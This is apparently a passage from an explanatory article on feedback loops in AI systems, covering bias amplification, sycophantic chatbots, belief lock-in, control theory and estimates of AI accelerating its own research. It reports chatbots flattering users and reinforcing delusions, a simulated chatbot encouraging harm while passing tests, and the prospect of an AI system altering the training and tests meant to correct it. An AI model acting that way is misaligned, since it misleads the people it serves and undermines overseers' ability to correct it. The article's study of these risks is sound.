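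A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Since they gave these answers before seeing the network's, they had learned the bias and were not just copying it.

To compare this with human influence, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people who had seen the first group's judgements. In two other versions, they misled participants about whose answers were being shown. The table shows the increase in how often participants' first answers were "more sad", compared with before they saw anyone else's answers.

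| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Rise in "more sad" first answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

The AI label strongly affected whether people deferred immediately, while the bias they learned depended on both the label and the answers. The human intermediaries had not amplified the bias, so they had less to pass on.

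One trip round this loop roughly doubled the bias, from 3 points in the first group to an average rise of about 6 in the last. Extrapolating that gain would be a mistake. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the last group's answers or test whether the learned bias lasted, and people who did the task alone lost most of their bias with practice.

Other experiments extended the result. In one, people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. After they had seen AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of them white men, they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. In another, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the number made their estimates more biased, while an accurate algorithm made them more accurate. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants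 thought the biased one had influenced them less.

### Flattery and trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that take the user's side, whereas the network in the face experiment answered without regard to what the participants wanted to hear. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

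Cheng and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in March 2026, covered three experiments and 2,405 people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those with a critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

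The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified, and some of the difference may come from that criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison instead. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The researchers kept the model fixed and cleared its memory after every session, so any change over time had to come from the users.

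People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with real social contact than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. They were not significantly surer of their own views than the neutral group. The effects are small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support was likely to do harm.

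In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Selecting chatbots by these people's stated preferences would have favoured flattery, whereas ranking Twitter posts by users' stated preferences produced a calmer feed than ranking by engagement. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on preferences like these will make later models more sycophantic, but their experiments did not include such training.

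### Reports of delusions

In 2025 Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt it after he described the idea to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true. When the reporters gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini and Claude, however, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that the accumulated text helped sustain the delusion, regardless of which company's model generated the replies.

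Dohnány and colleagues propose that such cases develop through "bidirectional belief amplification", in which a chatbot's tendency to agree and a person's existing biases reinforce each other over a long exchange, while the person becomes more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from other people. Case reports make this mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how often it happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Someone developing a delusion may also seek out a chatbot because other people have stopped agreeing with them.

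In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate does not measure how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so many of that many users will be ill for other reasons. Estimating the chatbot's contribution would require recording people's symptoms before they start using it, then comparing similar people who use it to different degrees.

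### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a society-wide feedback loop. Language models learn people's beliefs from their writing and repeat those beliefs to users. Users then write more text expressing the same beliefs, and developers train new models on it. They hypothesize that this loop reduces the diversity of opinion and can entrench false beliefs.

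A chatbot could make people more confident in a claim even if it reported public opinion accurately. Suppose a typical person gives some claim a 55% chance of being true, and once a month everyone asks a chatbot that reflects the average view. If people count each answer as fresh evidence, a tenth as strong as the average view itself, the typical person reaches 88% after two years, and someone who began at 27% reaches 68%. Their confidence rises because they have counted the same opinions repeatedly, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

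Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations and in records of real conversations with GPT models. In the records, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but the drop could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or encouraged people to use them for different tasks. A drop in the variety of messages also doesn't necessarily mean that users' beliefs became less varied.

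Chatbots can weaken a belief as well as confirm it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a GPT-4 model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most of these people moved towards the prevailing view, as the lock-in hypothesis would predict. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that chatbots always entrench what each user already thinks.

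Sycophancy would help preserve differences of opinion among users, because the chatbot agrees with each of them, while lock-in would reduce those differences by giving everyone the same answer. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the question. A user who asks about a quarrel supplies an opinion for the chatbot to agree with, but one who asks about an unfamiliar subject often does not.

### How much of the loop each study followed

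| Study | Model's weights | Conversation | People's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Updated once, partly on real users' ratings | Ordinary use | Not reported |
| Williams and colleagues | Retrained repeatedly on ratings | One or two exchanges | Simulated, with fixed rules for ratings |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed while revising | Eight revisions | Automatic tests instead of people |
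| Glickman and Sharot | Trained once on people's answers | Separate answers | Changed over 300 trials |
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | Fixed | Eight rounds | Measured after one conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week experiment | Fixed | Cleared after each session | Measured over three weeks |

Williams and colleagues closed the training loop, and Chen and colleagues closed the loop within a conversation, but neither used real people. The experiments with real people measured a model's effect on its users but did not train the model on their later responses. So none of these studies retrained a model on ratings from people an earlier version had already influenced.

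That missing step could make the training loop stronger than it appears from a single round. In the earlier example, each round multiplied the odds of flattery by 1.25. If people who had grown used to flattery approved of 80% of flattering replies instead of 75%, the multiplier would rise to 1.33. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood by the same sycophantic model as the weeks went on, but the experiment did not test whether this made them less willing to approve of a candid one.

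## Whether learned feedback differs from the classical cases

The argument that learning systems can fail in ways control engineers never met has six premises:

1. Classical guarantees assume a known system, a stable rule and a measurable state.
2. In a learning system, the data rewrite the rule.
3. The state has too many dimensions for a single loop gain.
4. The people in the loop adapt.
5. The learner may profit from the loop.
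6. Many services share one model, so their loops move together.

The premises alone do not prove the conclusion that some failures will have no classical precedent, because a system can lose its guarantee and still fail in a familiar way. For example, an aircraft flying outside the range its engineers tested may stall. A failure is new only if people could not have predicted or repaired it from what they knew of earlier cases.

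### Guarantees for partly known systems

Control theory works with explicit descriptions, such as differential equations, while a neural network's behaviour is implicit in its weights. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that engineers cannot transfer safety guarantees directly from explicit systems to learned ones.

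Yet engineers can give guarantees for a system they know only in part. Suppose the adaptive controller's system, y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t), also has random disturbances, and a is unknown. The engineers run 100 short trials, fit an estimate â to the results, and set the controller to u = −â·y. If y varies in the trials about as much as the disturbances do, â will typically be off by about 0.1. The loop gain, a − â, therefore almost certainly lies between −0.3 and 0.3, which makes the loop stable.

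Dean (2021), in *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, proves a result of this kind for linear systems with many variables. She also shows that when a controller uses a learned model to estimate position from camera images, the loop stays stable if the design allows for the model's errors or if the training data are dense enough.

When the loop involves people, Dean analyses only its next step, because researchers cannot measure a borrower's or viewer's state well, predict it reliably, or agree on a mathematical objective for it. Ullrich and colleagues describe a similar limit. Engineers can already use predictive safety filters, which check a proposed action against a model of the system and override it if it looks dangerous. Car makers can model a car well enough to do this, but nobody has a comparable model of what someone will believe after reading a thousand posts.

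### Adaptive control and the changing rule

Data were already changing the rules of adaptive controllers, such as the X-15's, in the 1960s. This gives control engineers a strong reply to the claim that such changes make learning systems different. The remedies for parameter drift in adaptive controllers also have counterparts in machine learning. Bounds on settings correspond to limits on how far a new model may depart from the old one, leakage to a penalty that pulls a model back towards a default, and probing to exploration.

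It is also possible to describe retraining as a fixed rule. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, propose viewing neural-network training as a dynamical system whose state is the weights. With feedback from deployment, this becomes

w(t+1) = U(w(t), D(w(t)))

where w is the weights, D is the data that the deployed model helps to produce, and U is the training procedure. The data change w, but U can stay the same for years.

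The claim is stronger when U changes too. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the reward signal as well as the data, so earlier training runs were a poor basis for predicting the results of the new one. If an AI system helps write its successor's training code, changes to U become part of the loop.

### Many dimensions

A large model has billions of weights, and an error in one can affect the others. A small version of this problem occurs in adaptive control, where a controller that estimates ten numbers needs data that vary in ten independent ways.

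Mathematicians can summarise many interacting quantities by the largest factor by which any combination of them grows per round, called the dominant eigenvalue. Suppose x is the excess of angry posts in a feed and z is the excess in what people write:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.6z(t)

z(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + 0.5z(t)

Either excess would halve each round if the other stayed at zero. If both start at 1, both are 1.1 a round later, and they keep growing by 10% a round. This growth factor, 1.1, is the dominant eigenvalue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to summarize five interconnected, growing inputs to AI research in one number.

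The dominant eigenvalue alone can still be misleading. If instead x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 10z(t) and z(t+1) = 0.5z(t), the dominant eigenvalue is only 0.5, so both variables eventually decay to zero. But when x starts at 0 and z at 1, x jumps to 10 in the first round and doesn't fall below 1 until the eighth. The eigenvalue also describes only small changes around a given state. Stein and Raidl warn that average growth rates for tiny errors can miss the rapid growth of a larger error.

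Neural-network training departs from the simple theory. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, multiplies the distance from a minimum by 1 − ηc, where η is the step size and c is the curvature of the loss. At c = 2/η, the loop gain is −1 and training should be on the verge of instability. Yet networks often train at this edge while the loss continues to fall over time. Stein and Raidl list this among several phenomena that researchers did not expect from conventional ideas about optimisation. They argue that some of the difficulty in understanding training may be irreducible, because removing its causes would change how networks learn.

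Engineers may not need to understand a model's weights to control its output. Arup measured how walkers pushed the Millennium Bridge without modelling their muscles, and a developer can similarly track the share of flattering replies. The risk is choosing the wrong measure. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harm in 2% of users while its standard test scores stayed the same.

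### People who adapt and learners that profit

People were also part of the feedback loops on the bridge and in the stock market. Recommender systems differ in that people can learn how the ranking works and change their behaviour in response, but economists and epidemiologists have studied such responses for decades. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people seem to have become less careful when cases fell and more careful when they rose. This negative feedback made some policies less effective than expected but also limited the spread.

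A simple model can show the harm in ignoring how people respond to decisions. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If a lender relaxes its rules to lend to applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, those applicants' scores fall by 15 points on average. Dean shows that some fairness rules intended to help disadvantaged groups can harm those groups in this way.

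A learner may score higher on its objective by changing its users, through auto-induced distributional shift, and this is harder to match with a classical case. A control engineer could call such changes the correct solution to a badly stated problem, since the designers left the users' interests out of the objective. Advertisers have also long profited from changing people's tastes. But a boiler controller has a short list of possible actions, which its designers can check for loopholes. A chatbot's designers cannot make such a list, because it can produce almost any text and the highest-scoring text may differ for each user.

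### One model in many services

Developers often build many services on the same base model. Four services might each have a loop gain of 0.3 if they used separate models. If they all feed one shared model, their combined gain is 1.2, which is enough for runaway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar result for AI research, where sharing improvements between organisations can make the field self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

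Sharing a model also stops errors from cancelling. If 100 services have independent models with errors of about 10 points in random directions, the average of their outputs is off by about one point. If they share a model with an error of 10 points, the average is off by the full 10. Comparing the services wouldn't reveal the error, because they all have it.

The mathematics of coupled loops is not new, however, and the Amazon booksellers' two rules were each harmless alone but unstable together. A shared model can also be easier to repair. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o for its users in about a day, whereas 100 separate models with the same fault would each have needed their own repair.

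### The complex-systems argument

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that deep networks are complex adaptive systems, whose many parts adapt to their surroundings and to one another. He compared these networks to traffic, ecosystems and financial markets, where attempts at control often have unintended effects. For instance, new roads attract more drivers, and low doses of antibiotics let resistant bacteria survive. He argued that reliability, modularity and redundancy, three principles engineers rely on, do not solve such problems.

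Steinhardt acknowledged that neurons in a network, unlike people in a market, are not agents. But he thought that groups of neurons might develop something like goals, and that a network and its users together form a larger adaptive system. He recommended using a variety of models, training them to have limited aims, and avoiding positive feedback, especially if it could rapidly increase a model's abilities or change its goals.

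His warning concerned unchecked positive feedback. A rule against all positive feedback would be too broad, because such feedback amplifies without running away when the loop gain is below 1, and a chess program that improves by playing itself depends on it. A more practical rule for developers would be to estimate the loop gain and install a limiter before running the loop.

Some critics found the argument weakly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to control. Steinhardt's definition avoids this, since it mentions only interacting parts that adapt. But it covers so many systems that calling a network complex predicts little about how it will fail. Stein and Raidl note that researchers still disagree about which properties make a system complex and how to measure them. They separately examine sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and dependence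 on context, which is more useful because an engineer can test for each one.

Critics also objected that Steinhardt's examples mostly involve a single attempt at control, even though people can learn from repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt removes half the remaining error, and the system then changes enough to add one unit. The error never disappears but settles at two units before each correction. Repeated correction works only if people can see the error and survive it. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model after a few days, but antibiotic resistance caused by a low dose can't be undone by the doctor who prescribed it.

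### What the older cases leave unexplained

The table sorts the main failure patterns by how closely they match something people already knew.

| Group | Failure pattern | Nearest counterpart | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pattern, new setting | Lenders or police never see the cases that would correct their errors | Adaptive controller with too little variation in its data | Probing can harm people |
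| Old pattern, new setting | Retraining runs away or alternates between predictions | Loop gain too high, or corrections that overshoot | The loop gain depends on how people respond |
| Old pattern, new setting | Training on ratings spreads flattery | Controller with a faulty sensor | The output can influence the person giving the rating |
| Old pattern, new setting | Accounts followed under X's algorithm remain after it is off | Hysteresis in a thermostat | The memory is in people's choices and perhaps their opinions |
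| Old pattern, new setting | A shared model spreads an error across services | Coupled loops | One update changes every loop at once |
| Known from other sciences | Early luck decides which item or district gets attention | Urn models in probability | Software repeats the process for millions of items |
| Known from other sciences | Model collapse | Genetic drift | Developers can keep the original data |
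| Known from other sciences | Writers or loan applicants adapt to a model | Economic forecasts that change behaviour | The model can treat each person differently |
| Known from other sciences | A user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief | Delusions shared by two people | One chatbot can reach millions of people |
| Candidate for novelty | A system gains by changing its users | Advertising | Training can find a method that nobody intended |
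| Candidate for novelty | A chatbot harms a few users but passes average tests | Car software that detects emissions tests | Engineers wrote the car software deliberately |
| Candidate for novelty | An AI system helps to build its successor | Tools that make better tools | The system may alter the training and tests meant to correct it |

Engineers know what to look for in the old patterns, though it is harder to measure than it was on the bridge. The patterns from other sciences were new to many software developers but were already known in those fields.

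The three candidates have a familiar cause. An economist could have predicted that rewarding a system for long-term engagement creates an incentive to change its users. The form of the failure is harder to foresee, because training can produce a strategy that nobody specified, and engineers cannot design a limiter for a strategy they have not imagined. The main evidence for the first two candidates comes from simulations designed so that manipulation increased the system's reward. The third is already happening to some extent, and researchers have tried to estimate how strong its loop is.

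### AI systems that help to build AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replies that neither step in this loop is automatic, since a better model may not help with the tasks that hold research back, and more research may not produce a better model.

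Cunningham and colleagues model the loop through algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. E is the percentage increase in the pace of improvement when A rises by 1%, with staff and computing power held fixed. The threshold is E = 1, at which A doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before if E = 0.5, and 0.71 times as long if E = 1.5. At E = 1.5, if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many more would follow within the next 2.4 years under the formula, so something outside it would have to stop the acceleration.

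To estimate whether the loop has crossed the threshold, they rearrange the condition as a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and put the last quantity at about 6.5. Each one-point gain on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

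Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which puts the product at about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In September 2026, they concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself but seemed to be strengthening.

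The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 19%. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% exceeds. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again.

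A loop may stay above the threshold only briefly, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%, and further improvements to it can't bring the reduction above 50%.

#### Later estimates

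*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Under the paper's main assumptions, if AI could do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold.

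He expresses each kind of progress as a return that has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. He estimates a return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for the range of tasks and 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would make self-sustaining acceleration less likely, so this result is not quite a forecast.

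In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Human researchers were still in control, and Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to key stages of training entirely on its own.

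Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. That gives Anthropic a reason to welcome a finding of rapid progress, though it was METR that reached the finding.

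A doubling of speed does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because a loop with a gain of 0.5 also doubles a steady input before its output levels off. Showing self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising while staff and computing power stayed fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but steady growth in compute may still be necessary. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites sceptics who observe that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing faster than its models' abilities.

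The loop may be stronger, judging by staff reports. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain that staff reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 index points apart. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people can finish their own tasks faster without speeding up overall research by the same amount.

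Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it does depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which METR's speed-up figure does not measure.

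A more direct test would compare how well successive models do research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Calendar time is a poor measure of that work. If one improvement takes ten researchers a year and the next needs 50% more work but has twenty researchers, the second takes only nine months.

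### What "unstudied" means

A failure can seem new because nobody has looked for it before. Outside researchers can rearrange a user's feed, but they rarely determine the loop gain because they cannot retrain the platform's model.

Short experiments are least informative about the strongest loops. If a platform retrained its model once a month, a three-month experiment would capture about 88% of the final effect at a loop gain of 0.5, 27% at 0.9 and 3% at 0.99. Most of the field experiments on feeds and political views lasted less than three months.

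AI companies could supply some of the figures needed to estimate the loop. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on one of these, how much the companies spend on running models for research. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each. Tadepalli estimates that learning the rate of efficiency progress would by itself resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration can sustain itself. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.
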